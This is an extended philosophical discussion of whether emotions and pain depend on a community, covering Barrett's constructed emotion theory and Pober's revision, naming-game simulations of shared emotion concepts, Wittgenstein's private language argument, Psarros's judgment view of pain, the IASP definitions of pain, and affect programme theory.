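The third objection is about creatures that lack emotion concepts. If Barrett is right, infants and animals have emotions only when a concept-user ascribes emotions to them. Pober finds it unclear what scientists who study animal fear would then be studying. He also asks why ascribing emotions should create them only in living creatures, since we could presumably make our dead ancestors sad by thinking of them as sad. Barrett accepts the conclusion about dogs and infants, so the objection will mainly persuade people who are more certain that dogs feel fear than that her theory is true. The conclusion about ancestors is harder to accept, but she could avoid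 it by requiring a present bodily state for the observer to categorise, which her X term seems to supply.

### Pober's revision

Pober keeps most of the theory, including the idea that an emotion is an act of categorisation, but changes the parts that cause problems. In Pober's version, nobody can create an emotion in someone else. When the therapist takes Portnoy to be angry, this creates a mental state only in the therapist, which Pober calls imputing an emotion. Having an emotion and imputing one lead to different behaviour. Someone who is afraid may hide, whereas someone who imputes fear to another person may comfort them. Portnoy therefore has the emotion that his own brain produces, however many people impute a different one to him.

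To allow for error, Pober borrows from the philosophy of perception the idea that how things seem to a person can conflict with what the person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines look unequal even to a viewer who knows that they are the same length. Similarly, Portnoy can seem to himself to be angry and still refuse to believe it, and he is then wrong. This fits the man who shouts that he isn't angry, but not a patient who sincerely felt angry for years and later concludes that it had been fear all along. On Pober's account, anyone who seems to himself to be angry is angry, so the patient's conclusion must be mistaken.

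Pober suggests that the concepts of basic emotions such as fear are innate in at least all mammals. He compares them to the concepts of object and agent, which some developmental psychologists think infants are born with. Cultures could still link the same innate concept to different things. As examples, he cites Barrett's reports that Russians experience sadness as something closer to physical agony while Americans experience it as loss, and that the Turkish category *kizginlik* includes both sadness and anger.

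The appeal to innate concepts is the weakest part of the revision. Pober needs them because his first change ruled out Barrett's way of attributing emotions to dogs, but he offers no independent evidence that dogs have a concept of fear. The appeal also moves him closer to the affect programme view, although he does not think that each emotion comes with a ready-made feeling and pattern of behaviour. If fear needs only an innate concept, other people are not necessary for learning to be afraid, though they affect what the concept becomes associated with and may teach more complex emotions.

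On the revised theory, emotions can be social in origin, but what makes a state anger is entirely inside the angry person's brain. Pober thinks this matters for psychology. If a social practice were what all cases of anger had in common, knowing about it would tell us little about the mechanism in an angry person's head or about how far they could have controlled the anger, which bears on whether to blame them.

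### Do other minds only transmit the concept?

Pober's best evidence comes from Barrett's text. Barrett describes buying Queen Anne's lace and putting it in a vase on her desk because it reminds her of a friend. Nobody else is involved at that moment, but she says the flower still depends on other minds "in some distal way", because "other minds were necessary to transmit the categories in the first place". Pober takes this as a point about causal history, like saying that a fragile glass was made in a factory.

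Read alone, the passage concedes his point, but other passages suggest a stronger claim. Barrett says that every experience of emotion invokes shared meaning, even when no one else is present, and that money stops having value for people who withdraw their agreement. We can test how far the comparison goes by imagining that the agreement disappears overnight. If a government cancels a banknote while its owner is asleep, the note is no longer money in the morning. Now suppose that everyone except the clerk forgets overnight what anger is. The clerk wakes up agitated, thinks of the manager and categorises the agitation as before. The anger still makes sense of the clerk's bodily state and prepares the clerk for a confrontation, but the clerk can no longer communicate it to anyone or use it to put pressure on the manager. So of the four functions that Barrett lists, only communication and social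 influence require other people at the time.

If anger required all four, the clerk would have stopped being angry without noticing any change. The flower in the vase suggests that Barrett would not say this. She therefore seems, from her wording, to concede that a single episode can take place wholly within a person who has already learned the concept. She does not concede Pober's whole position, because she also allows that observers can create emotions in others, and Pober says his conclusion follows only if they cannot.

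*Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) gives another account of the community's role, using the philosopher Brian Epstein's distinction between grounding and anchoring. *Grounding* makes a particular social fact true, while *anchoring* sets up the category. For example, being printed by the right agency grounds the fact that a certain note is a dollar, and law and general acceptance anchor the rule that notes from that agency are dollars. On this account, the individual's bodily state and its categorisation ground an instance of emotion, while the community's consensus anchors the emotion category.

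This suits Barrett better than Pober's choice between constitution and causal history. On this reading, the community gives the clerk a concept and also settles what counts as anger. But anchoring alone does not make anger like money. Scientists also set up their categories together, and in another footnote Barrett describes the quark as a category that physicists concocted to stand for something they believe exists in nature. Quarks would presumably be unchanged if physicists dropped the category. To keep the comparison with money, Barrett has to say what anger would lose if people dropped the category of anger. The clearest answer is the power to communicate and to make demands on others, but one can doubt that anger needs either.

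### Barrett's later statements

Barrett has revised the theory since Pober's main target appeared. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida treat pleasantness and arousal as features that the brain computes while it makes sense of signals from the body and the world, and they no longer hold that emotions arise from categorising affect. The clerk's unpleasant agitation would then be part of what the brain produces, and X would be the incoming signals. This is a difficulty for Pober, who distinguishes emotions from other categorisations by their focus on affect, but it doesn't weaken his argument that the categorising takes place in one brain.

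Barrett and Lida also complain that scientists confuse a category of emotion with an instance of it. A community might be essential to the category of anger without being any part of the clerk's anger this morning. Their version of the dandelion example is also less like money. They say that whether a dandelion is food, a weed or a flower depends on the individual's goal in the situation, but an individual's goal isn't enough to make a sheet of paper legal tender.

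Barrett still holds that emotions require a perceiver. In *What's Real?*, Barrett and Theriault (2025) contrast a tradition in which emotions exist independently of anyone who perceives them with their own, in which emotions emerge from relations that always include a perceiver. But the clerk can perceive the clerk's own body, so this view does not by itself require a second person.

Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) concluded that basic emotion theory explains emotion while Barrett's theory explains feeling, so the two could complement each other. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, saying that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two theories are irreconcilable. So Barrett is not saying that the clerk's anger is a surge in the body and that the concept affects only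 how the surge feels.

### Two simulations of shared emotion concepts

If emotion categories depend on a community's agreement, people must reach that agreement without being able to feel each other's bodies. In 2026, two teams that both included Takato Horii of the University of Osaka simulated this process with pairs of artificial agents playing a naming game. One agent proposes a symbol, and the other accepts or rejects it according to how well the symbol fits its own internal state. Neither agent can access the other's state.

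In the model by Nomura and colleagues, two agents each sense only their own energy and temperature, on scales from 0 to 5. They can cool down, warm up, eat, play or sleep. For example, eating raises energy by two points, while warming up lowers energy by one point and raises temperature by one. Both start out preferring moderate energy, but one prefers to be hot and the other cold. They have 15 symbols, which mean nothing at first. When one agent rejects a symbol, the agent that proposed it shifts its own preference towards the bodily state it predicts from the rejecting agent's symbol.

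Over many rounds the two sets of preferences converged somewhere between their starting points. The symbols also came to stand for actions. Early on, many meant cooling, warming or eating, because the agents kept changing temperature and using up energy. Once their preferences matched, some symbols that had meant "eat" came to mean "sleep". Nomura and colleagues call this result the emergence of the social reality of emotion, but they had defined social reality as similar preferences plus a working set of symbols, and had built in a rule that an agent gives way after a rejection. The model shows that bodily goals and symbols can adjust to each other through such exchanges, but none of its symbols corresponds to anything as specific as anger or fear.

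*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday emotions. It used recordings of actors speaking in eight ways, including happily, angrily and fearfully. One agent received the facial movements and voices of twelve men as if they were its own reactions, and the other received those of twelve women. Each also received a simulated bodily signal that varied in pleasantness and arousal. For each recording, the agents exchanged one of nine signs.

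Zhang and colleagues compared selective acceptance with two alternatives, in which the listener either rejected or accepted every sign. They also varied the second agent's body, for instance by making happy recordings produce an unpleasant bodily signal. The table gives the agents' average agreement over ten runs, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Bodily signals | Reject every sign | Accept selectively | Accept every sign |
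|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Same pattern in both agents | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Happy signal reversed in one agent | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Weak pleasantness signal in one agent | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Weak arousal signal in one agent | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Agents with different bodies could therefore agree on signs, as long as each could reject signs that did not fit its own state. Communication mostly changed which sign an agent gave to a recording and had little effect on the structure of its underlying representations. An agent with a weak arousal signal grouped angry recordings together more reliably after communicating, with its score rising from 31% to 53%. Its partner did worse on most emotions than it would have done with a partner whose body matched its own.

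Zhang and colleagues gave the agents bodily signals because, on Barrett's theory, people form emotion categories by combining sensations from inside the body with what they see and hear. Signs that tracked only faces and voices would stand for categories of expression rather than emotion. The agents could agree without any bodily signal, as the first row of the table shows, but adding one made their signs better match the emotions the actors had portrayed. For the first agent, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

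That improvement is weak evidence about real bodies, because Zhang and colleagues generated each bodily signal from the recording's emotion label. The signal for an angry recording drifted towards a fixed combination of displeasure and arousal, and the signal for a happy recording drifted towards a different one. The agents never saw the labels, but the signals gave them much of the same information. This method also gave each emotion a consistent bodily pattern, which Barrett argues real emotions lack.

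The models also differ in where they locate the shared concept. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each agent keeps its own categories, which communication has brought into line with its partner's. This resembles Pober's picture, in which other people help to form a concept that then belongs to one brain. In Nomura and colleagues' model, the two agents share one table that links symbols to actions, so they share meanings by design. Neither team set out to test whether an emotion needs a community after its members have learned the concept. A simulation could partly address that question by separating the agents after training and checking which functions of the concept each one kept.

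## Pain as something settled by shared language and recognition

Barrett's account of anger extends to pain only if pain also depends on a category that people learn from one another. Most arguments that pain depends on such a category start from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asked how a word such as "pain" could mean anything, given that each person seems to feel only their own. Several later writers have tried to draw a conclusion about pain itself from this question about language.

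### How a child learns to say "it hurts"

Wittgenstein pictures a child who has hurt himself and cries. Adults teach him exclamations and, later, sentences, so a child who would once have howled over a grazed knee can now say "my knee hurts". On this account, the sentence replaces the howl. It does not describe the howl or report something the child has inspected inside himself. Wittgenstein called these learned expressions "new pain-behaviour". As Hauptli notes in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein offered this as one way sensation words might get their meaning, and did not say it was the only one.

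The account helps explain why people talk about their own pain differently from other people's. A nurse can doubt whether the cook with the burned hand is in pain, and can find out. The cook cannot doubt it, so Wittgenstein thought it odd for the cook to claim to *know* it, except perhaps as a joke. The cook's "I'm in pain" replaces a howl and, like a howl, is not based on an investigation.

Wittgenstein also asked why a dog cannot simulate pain. Someone might train a dog to howl when nothing hurts, but the dog still would not be pretending, because the surroundings that would make the howl a pretence are missing. Lying, he says, is something people have to learn. So faking pain depends on a social practice. He did not draw the same conclusion about being in pain, and the child in his example is already hurt and crying when the adults start to teach him.

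### A diary that nobody else could read

Wittgenstein asks whether someone could have words for sensations that nobody else could understand. He imagines a person who keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever a certain sensation occurs. The sensation has no outward expression, so the diarist cannot explain "S" to anybody. The diarist writes "S" on Monday and again on Thursday, after having what seems to be the same sensation.

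For "S" to mean something, the diarist must be able to use it wrongly, but it is hard to say what would make Thursday's entry wrong. The diarist cannot ask anyone or check the sensation against a burn or a wince, and has only the impression that it matches Monday's. Whatever seems right to the diarist will then be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can speak of "right" here at all. He had already made the same point about rules in general, arguing that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule "privately". The word "pain" does not have this problem because people in pain wince, cry and nurse their injuries, which lets adults teach the word and correct a child who misuses it.

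It is unclear whether the argument requires that other people actually check how a speaker uses words, or only that they could. Wittgenstein calls obeying a rule a custom, which suggests a community that corrects mistakes. But he also imagines people who speak only in monologue, and an explorer who learns to translate them by watching what they do as they talk. Nobody had checked how these people used their words before the explorer arrived, although somebody could have. If their monologues are a language, the argument requires only that others could check.

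### The beetle in the box

In Wittgenstein's other famous illustration, each person in a group has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, that use cannot be to name the thing in the box.

Wittgenstein uses the story to warn against one picture of how sensation words work. If "pain" were a label for an object that only its owner could see, the object would have nothing to do with what the word means. He rejects this picture without denying that the feeling exists or matters. When an imagined critic presses him to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it, he asks what difference could be greater.

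The argument therefore supports the claim that nobody could have the *concept* of pain without public criteria for applying it, but not the claim that nothing could be *in pain* without them. Wittgenstein separates the two issues when he asks whether human agreement decides what is true and false. He answers that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say in it is true or false. He compares this with measurement, which requires a shared method and fairly constant results. Nobody could have said that a tree was ten metres tall before people had metres, but introducing the unit did not change the tree's height. In the same way, a community can settle what "pain" means without settling whether the cook is in pain.

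A defender of the social view can reply that pain differs from the height of a tree because being in pain requires experiencing something *as* pain, which requires the concept of pain. This may be true, but it is a further premise about experience that the private language argument does not support. A child who cries before having the concept counts against it, unless one is prepared to say that the child is not yet in pain.

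Section 281 of the book comes closest to a constitutive claim. An imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein's view amounts to saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that one can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees or is conscious. This ties talk of pain to behaviour, but most of the relevant behaviour is unlearned. The tie is also to a kind of creature and not to each episode, so a cook who keeps a straight face still meets the condition. The resemblance can be quite distant. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021), a book chapter named after the remark, begins with a giant squid in a television programme, whose response to a threat immediately struck the chapter's author as fear. A squid has no part in anyone's language, so if it qualifies, the condition is not social.

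### Expression as part of the pain

Some writers who draw on Wittgenstein go further than he did. Kayahan Dal (2026), in *"I Am in Pain" As A Political Speech Act*, argues that putting pain into words is constitutive of pain. On this view, saying "I am in pain" is an act like promising or apologising, by which the speaker asks for help and puts others under an obligation. Whether the act succeeds depends on who is speaking, since institutions believe some people more readily than others. Kayahan Dal also cites Nicola Waddie, who wrote in 1996 that language is part of the pain it seems to describe.

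The points about obligation and credibility are persuasive, but they do not depend on the constitutive claim and may even conflict with it. Disbelieving a migrant who reports pain is an injustice largely because the migrant is in pain. Kayahan Dal writes that disbelief annihilates the pain "at the social level", but the pain could still hurt as much as before. The disbelieved speaker lacks acknowledgement from others that the pain obliges them to respond. Dal also repeats Margo McCaffery's 1968 nursing rule that pain is whatever the person experiencing it says it is, which makes the patient the authority rather than the community.

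Kayahan Dal's article makes a stronger claim than Wittgenstein did because of how it reads section 281 of the Philosophical Investigations. In the article's paraphrase, only a living human being embedded in practices and shared criteria can say that it has sensations. Wittgenstein was discussing which creatures others can say have sensations, and he included whatever behaves like a human being.

### Rorty's courtesy to babies

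The American philosopher Richard Rorty gave the community a larger role in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He adopted the view of Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, that all awareness of what sort of thing something is depends on language. Babies are an obvious difficulty for this view. A baby and a photoelectric cell can both tell red things from others, but people say that only the baby knows what red is like.

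Rorty thought that we credit babies with awareness before they can speak, but not a gadget that says "red" at the right moments, because we can more easily imagine talking with the baby. We can picture it remarking that something is hot, for example. On his view, crediting babies with awareness is a courtesy that speakers extend to those who might one day join their conversation. Machines that converse have since made this test harder to apply.

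Rorty also argued that, if anything, we say babies have feelings because we think it is wrong to hurt them, rather than the other way round, as people usually assume. On his account, we feel a sense of community with creatures we can imagine talking to, and we forbid one another to hurt them. Saying that they have feelings reminds us of that prohibition. He noted that pigs do better than koalas on intelligence tests, but people send pigs to slaughter and form societies to protect koalas because a pig's face is the wrong shape for the expressions that go with conversation.

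This describes well how people distribute their sympathy, but it would be a bizarre account of which creatures are in pain. A pig's pain would depend on the shape of its face, and doctors who once doubted that newborns feel pain would have withheld recognition from them without being mistaken. Rorty probably did not intend it that way, since he accepted that pain feels the same to a child before and after the child learns to talk. His claim is about who counts as one of us, a status that a community can confer, and he gives no reason to think that being in pain depends on having that status.

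### Psarros's comparison with justice

Psarros (2004), in *The Judgment-View of Pain*, tries not to separate the hurt from the status. He thinks most theories split pain into a factual side (bodily and behavioural reactions) and a moral side (how people treat those who suffer). These theories then need an explanation of how the two fit together, such as that people found pain awful and adopted a convention of preventing it.

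Psarros objects that people can only adopt a convention about something they can already pick out. They can agree on what to do about stray dogs because anyone can point to one. But a pain is a state of the person who has it, and others need that person's cooperation to observe it. He thinks this holds even with brain scans, since activity associated with pain would not normally refute someone's sincere statement that nothing hurts. People could instead agree to count as pain whatever anyone calls pain, but then the word would cover unknown and possibly unrelated things, like "beetle" in Wittgenstein's example.

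Psarros rejects the view that pain has no factual side and that people are in pain when their sensations or behaviour fit a norm their society enforces. Psarros connects this view with the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault, who emphasised how social power shapes attitudes to punishment and disease. If power alone fixed the norm, an inquisitor could declare that the prisoners in the dungeon were suffering from their unwillingness to tell the truth, not from torture, and nobody could say that the inquisitor was wrong. It would also be unclear how anyone could oppose such a norm, or what to say about foreigners who follow a different norm or animals that cannot understand any.

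In his own proposal, Psarros compares pain with justice. Every culture has some notion of justice, but no type of act is always just. Drawing the line halfway may be fair when two landowners quarrel over a boundary, but dividing stolen goods equally between the thief and the owner would be outrageous. Psarros calls justice a "formal" property, meaning that no list of physical features captures it and we have to consult norms to identify it. Enforcing a court's verdict is not enough to make it just, however, because defendants can appeal.

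He argues that pain has the same structure. "I have a headache" is an evaluative judgement, which is adequate or inadequate rather than true or false. He allows that third-person statements such as "She has toothache" can be true or false, though nobody can fully separate their truth from their adequacy.

Children have to learn which discomforts to call pain. If a small girl complains of pain at a light touch, adults teach her that people do not normally say "it hurts" in such cases. But she has what Psarros calls a "right of appeal", so if she keeps insisting, the adults should take her to a doctor. Someone who never complains of pain may have a rare inborn insensitivity to it, or may not have mastered the rules for expressing it, which cover grimaces and gestures as well as words.

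The rules also determine how much suffering a pain entitles someone to. Toothache and migraine give people an unconditional right to complain and oblige others to help. Psarros thinks the entitlement is weaker in normal labour, where people expect a certain amount of pain, and weaker still when a wound is healing.

These examples support less than he wants. They show that shared norms govern sympathy and treatment, but he describes all of them as pains, even though the claim on others varies from one to the next. A critic who thinks pain is simply a state of the organism could accept all of that.

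Psarros hopes that the right of appeal will let him keep society's norms without making the inquisitor's verdict final. An appeal makes sense only if the original verdict could have been mistaken. In the girl's case, the natural explanation of the mistake is that the touch really did hurt her. If so, the hurt was there before anyone upheld her complaint, and the doctor's job is to detect it. Psarros could answer that there is no fact beyond what a properly conducted appeal would decide. But an inquisition can hold appeals too. To explain what is wrong with the inquisitor's procedure, he seems to need a fact that the procedure should get right, and the obvious candidate is what the prisoner feels.

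### The nervous system, reflexes and animals

Psarros says that a working system of nociceptors and nerves is necessary for perceiving pain, so someone could not be in pain merely by mastering the social rules. But he denies that the normal functioning of this system causes the perception. In his view, only its malfunctions act as causes, and they cause specific disorders of pain perception. This is hard to accept in the cook's case, where the heat of the pan and the nerve activity it sets off look like ordinary causes of the pain.

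He also considers the objection that crying, flinching and certain postures accompany pain in all higher vertebrates. He replies that the same reflexes can accompany fear, surprise or sorrow. Torturers want their victims to suffer, and would not describe their work as producing reflexes. And if pain were a set of reflexes, surgeons could paralyse a patient's muscles instead of giving an anaesthetic.

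The last example, a patient who is paralysed but awake during an operation, is a good argument against equating pain with reflexes, but it also creates a problem for Psarros. The patient cannot say that she is in pain, and the surgeons may believe she is asleep, so nobody around her makes any judgement about her pain. Psarros can say that she silently judges herself to be in pain, but then other people matter only because they once taught her how to judge. They are part of the history of her pain, as with the castaway on the island.

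The same difficulty arises with animals. Psarros asks why people would let a biology student cut open a live worm but not a live dog. He suggests that whether ascribing pain to an animal is adequate depends on how intensely the animal interacts with us and how strong our bonds with it are. He considers it an advantage that this explanation does not mention the animal's nervous system.

Read strictly, the claim implies that a stray dog with a broken leg is a less suitable subject for talk of pain than a pet with the same injury. Psarros then writes, more mildly, that people have difficulty *noticing* the pain of animals that do not share their surroundings, which implies that the pain is there to be noticed. On this milder reading, the bonds affect whether people notice pain and care about it, and few people would disagree. The strict reading commits him to a version of the view he rejected,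 since prisoners in a dungeon may have no bonds with anyone who could speak up for them.

### The definition of 1979 and the patients it left in doubt

Psarros hoped that his view could help doctors agree on an account of pain. Geniusas (2020), in *Beyond Naturalism and Social Constructionism*, complains that social scientists who treat pain as cultural have never defined it. He distinguishes moderate constructionism, which holds that society shapes how people conceive of, express and react to pain, from an extreme form, which holds that society also shapes the experience. Even the extreme form is mainly a claim about what influences pain, rather than what pain is. An explicit attempt to include other people in the definition came from medicine.

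In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either accompanies tissue damage, whether actual or potential, or is "described in terms of such damage". The last phrase mattered to patients whose doctors could find no injury. According to a note attached to the definition, doctors should accept these patients' experience as pain if they regard it as pain and report it as others report pain from an injury. According to the same note, each person learns to apply the word "pain" through early experiences of injury, which is close to what Wittgenstein said about the crying child.

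Critics complained from 1996 onwards that the word "described" in the definition seemed to leave out those who cannot describe anything, such as newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals. The accompanying note stated that pain without any likely physical cause usually occurs "for psychological reasons". *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) argues that this wording encourages the belief that a pain is either real and in the body or imaginary and in the mind.

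They are concerned with what happens in the consulting room. A patient says it feels as if there were a knife in her back, and reasonably expects the doctor to explain why. The doctor examines her, orders scans and finds nothing. The doctor is now unsure what to do, and the patient comes to share that doubt in addition to her original discomfort. Others may come to regard her experience as invalid, imagined or even immoral.

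Cohen and colleagues wanted a definition of pain that favoured neither the patient's word nor the doctor's findings. They proposed that pain is a "mutually recognizable somatic experience" that reflects the person's apprehension of a threat to "their bodily or existential integrity". "Somatic" places the experience in the body without requiring damage there, and "apprehension" of a threat replaces the old reference to tissue damage. They use "existential integrity" to mean a living thing's ability to keep itself going as an independent whole.

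The phrase "mutually recognizable" is the social part of the proposal. Cohen and colleagues observe that people learn from others when it is correct to say that they are in pain, and that any mention of pain invites familiar questions about where it is, what it feels like and how long it has lasted. They also quote Wittgenstein's challenge to try, in a real case, to doubt someone else's fear or pain. The challenge suits the case of a man screaming with a crushed hand, but it fits chronic back pain badly because doctors do doubt such patients, and the proposal would have had no purpose without that doubt.

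### Treede's objection, and what "recognisable" means

Treede (2018), in *The International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, replied that the proposal described very well how to assess pain in other people but was unsuitable as a definition. His most serious objection was that it required an outside observer to recognize pain for it to exist, so pain would no longer be defined from the point of view of the person who has it. He added that science already has a concept, nociception, for what observers can establish from outside.

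That added claim is too hasty. A nurse who recognises pain in a patient's face has not observed any nerve activity, so recognising pain differs from measuring nociception. Whether the main criticism is fair depends on what "recognizable" means.

If the proposal means that somebody else must actually recognise the pain, then Treede is right, and the woman with the unexplained backache has no pain until a doctor believes her, which is the opposite of what the proposal was for. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some people in pain will not wish to share the experience. They still count a man who hides his toothache from everyone as being in pain, even though nobody else recognises it.

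It may instead mean only that others *could* recognise the pain. The hidden toothache and the castaway's then both qualify, just as a coin at the bottom of the sea is visible even if no one ever sees it. If an epidemic killed everyone except one woman with a toothache, her pain would also qualify, because another human being would recognise it if there were one. Wittgenstein similarly imagines people who speak only in monologue, whose words somebody could translate although nobody has. On this reading, a pain can exist without anyone else doing anything, so the definition does not claim that social practice constitutes pain.

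The phrase adds little under the weaker reading too, because it does not distinguish pain from hunger, breathlessness and anxiety, which Cohen and colleagues also mention as mutually recognisable states.

Cohen and colleagues write that pain is an experience that others of the same species can recognise. On an intermediate reading, this could mean that pain exists only in species whose members can read one another's distress. If so, a solitary animal that never learned or evolved to do this could not be in pain, however badly it was hurt. They give no argument for this restriction, and say they intended the definition for clinical situations. "Mutually recognizable" is probably best read as advice to doctors to start by assuming that another person can understand a patient's experience, which is very close to what Treede praised in the definition.

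### The definition of 2020

Milton Cohen, lead author on the 2018 proposal, sat on the task force that revised the official definition of pain two years later. The task force did not adopt the proposal. It still defined pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and required that experience to be "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage".

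The important change is from "described in terms of" to "resembling", because one experience can resemble another without anyone describing or comparing them. The task force had preferred "perceived as such damage" until the philosopher Murat Aydede pointed out that this might exclude people it wanted to include, since a newborn may not perceive anything *as* damage. Peter Singer and the two colleagues he brought in had suggested making the resemblance between experiences explicit. They defined being in pain as having a conscious experience that is similar, as an experience, to the kind tissue damage typically causes, and that the person would readily regard as undesirable. They wanted a separate list of signs by which others could tell that someone was in pain.

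Two of the notes to the new definition bear directly on the social accounts: one about learning the concept of pain, and one about humans and animals that cannot communicate. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, find the 1979 version of the first note difficult or even impossible to apply to fetuses and newborns, and some people who commented on the 2019 draft found its implications for infants unclear. The worry is understandable, but the two notes are consistent if learning the concept of pain is different from being in pain. A newborn has not learned the concept but may still be in pain. The notes are therefore compatible with the narrower conclusion of Wittgenstein's argument but not with the wider one.

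The wording on recognition became weaker. According to the 1979 note, doctors should accept a patient's report as pain. In the 2019 draft they were to accept and respect it, and in the final version only to respect it. The task force also replaced "subjective" with "personal", because many commenters on the draft feared that readers would take "subjective" to mean "not real". Raja and colleagues report that, of 808 respondents from 46 countries, 41.7% were satisfied with the draft definition and 41.5% were dissatisfied.

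### From "recognisable" to "recognised"

Cohen and Quintner returned to the subject with Asaf Weisman in the article that objects to paradoxes in the 2020 definition. They now think the word "resembling" is a problem because it leaves open who decides whether an experience resembles the kind that goes with tissue damage. A patient may be convinced that something in her back is injured while her doctor finds no evidence of it, and the definition offers no way to settle the disagreement. The three would therefore let the clinician's findings decide, whereas in 2018 Cohen and Quintner had tried to favour neither side.

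To reach their new definition of pain, Cohen and colleagues first drop "potential" damage, because almost anything could count as potential. They then replace tissue damage, which nobody has defined, with nociception in their widened sense. Pain becomes an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that is "contingent on nociception". They suggest that one could go further and call it a "mutually recognised experience contingent on nociception".

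They present the last step as consistent with the 2018 proposal, but they write "recognised" where the proposal has "recognisable". This may be a slip, and it is an easy one to make. Raja and colleagues, with Cohen as a co-author, also gave the 2018 wording as "mutually recognized" when they listed the rival definitions in 2020.

The two most recent versions differ on the case of a patient whose nociceptive system is active but whose doctors have not detected this. If pain is an unpleasant experience contingent on nociception, she is in pain and her doctors have missed it. If pain must also be mutually recognised, in the ordinary sense of "recognised", she is not in pain until they discover their mistake.

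## Emotions and pains as states of the individual organism

People who think that pain belongs to the individual can easily explain the case of the woman whose doctors have missed the activity in her nociceptive system. Those who hold this kind of view about pain, fear or anger agree that the state can exist without anyone else taking part, but they disagree about much else, including whether the individual has to be a living organism.

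### Affect programmes

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, holds that emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with "fundamental life-tasks", recurring problems such as danger and loss. On his account, each emotion has its own signal, physiology and kind of triggering event. All emotions start quickly, end soon and occur involuntarily. An automatic appraisal triggers them, and the responses that make up each emotion are coordinated. Ekman admits that his account goes beyond what researchers had established to what he thinks they are likely to find.

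Faucher (1999) points out in *Émotions fortes et constructionnisme faible* that the usual argument for affect programmes is an inference to the best explanation. Emotional responses are complex and well organised, but quick and largely involuntary. In fear, for example, a person's face, voice, posture and pulse all change together. Proponents explain this by proposing that the nervous system stores each set of responses and releases it as a unit.

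Ekman and two colleagues published an experiment in 1983 that supports the view that emotions are states of the individual organism. They told participants which facial muscles to contract, so that the participants made an emotional expression without realising it. The participants reported feeling the emotion, and they had the same kind of involuntary bodily changes that ordinary methods of inducing emotion produce. If only a learned script connected the parts of fear, moving a few muscles without knowing which script they belonged to should not have produced the other parts. A constructionist can reply that years of practice also link responses, and that some participants may have guessed what face they were making.

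### Fear from trigger to response

People are not born afraid of snakes. According to Faucher, newborns react emotionally to only a few things, including very loud sounds, loss of balance and bitter tastes. But some fears are much easier to learn than others. When the psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues paired pictures with electric shocks, people learned to fear snakes and spiders more readily than flowers or shapes, and the fear was harder to get rid of. Young rhesus monkeys acquire a lasting fear of snakes after watching another monkey panic at one a few times, but they don't learn to fear flowers by watching a monkey panic at one.

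A fixed response with a partly learned trigger makes evolutionary sense, because dangerous things do not look the same in every generation. The guide inherited a readiness to learn fear, and she may have learned this particular fear from a parent's scream.

The guide's brain appraises the coil as dangerous before she has formed any opinion about it. This appraisal starts the affect programme, so her eyes widen, she gasps and jumps back, and her heart speeds up. Ekman thinks the appraisal works fairly independently of belief, and Faucher compares it to a visual illusion. For example, someone who vomits a few hours after a meal may be unable to face the same dish for years, even after learning that a virus was to blame.

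A moment later she remembers her clients and composes her face, in keeping with display rules. Ekman found that the original expression can show briefly before the person hides it. Her heart is still pounding when the coil turns out to be a piece of rope.

Culture can affect both ends of this sequence. Mallon and Stich describe a model by the psychologist Robert Levenson, in which an inherited core sits between two layers of cultural learning, one affecting how a person interprets a situation and the other affecting what the person does about it. The psychologist Richard Lazarus described the core as a set of if-then links. For example, appraising something as an immediate and overwhelming physical danger leads to fright, while appraising it as "a demeaning offense against me and mine" leads to anger.

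The insulted clerk fits this model. Once the clerk appraises the manager's remark as demeaning, anger follows because of a link between appraisal and emotion that the clerk shares with people who have never seen an office. In this model, all the social factors in the case come before or after the anger.

Supporters of affect programmes disagree about how many everyday emotions these programmes explain. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, in *Affective Neuroscience*, traced a set of emotions to brain systems that humans share with other mammals. Ekman and Cordaro (2011), in *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic*, treat words such as "anger" as names for families of related states that are preprogrammed but also shaped by experience. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, are more cautious and count only some forms of anger and fear as biologically basic.

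Their caution seems right for long-lasting emotions. The Paul Ekman Group says that emotions typically last no more than an hour, whereas Averill's rules allow anger to last for days. If the clerk is still angry on Thursday about something the manager said on Monday, one run of an affect programme cannot fully account for the anger.

### Reading an emotion that is already there

Emotions help people deal with one another, and defenders of the individual view can use this fact against the social accounts. Darwin thought many expressions began as useful actions. Bristling fur makes an animal look bigger, and an animal that bares its teeth is ready to bite. Mallon and Stich report, in a draft of their paper, his hypothesis that such expressions lost their original use in humans but persisted because they had become a means of communication.

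A facial expression can communicate anger only if the anger is already there. A colleague who sees a clerk's jaw tighten has reason to step back, because a tight jaw is a sign that the clerk may be about to snap. If the anger began only when the colleague noticed it, noticing it could not serve as a warning. The colleague also could not be wrong about it, so nobody would have any reason to get better at reading faces.

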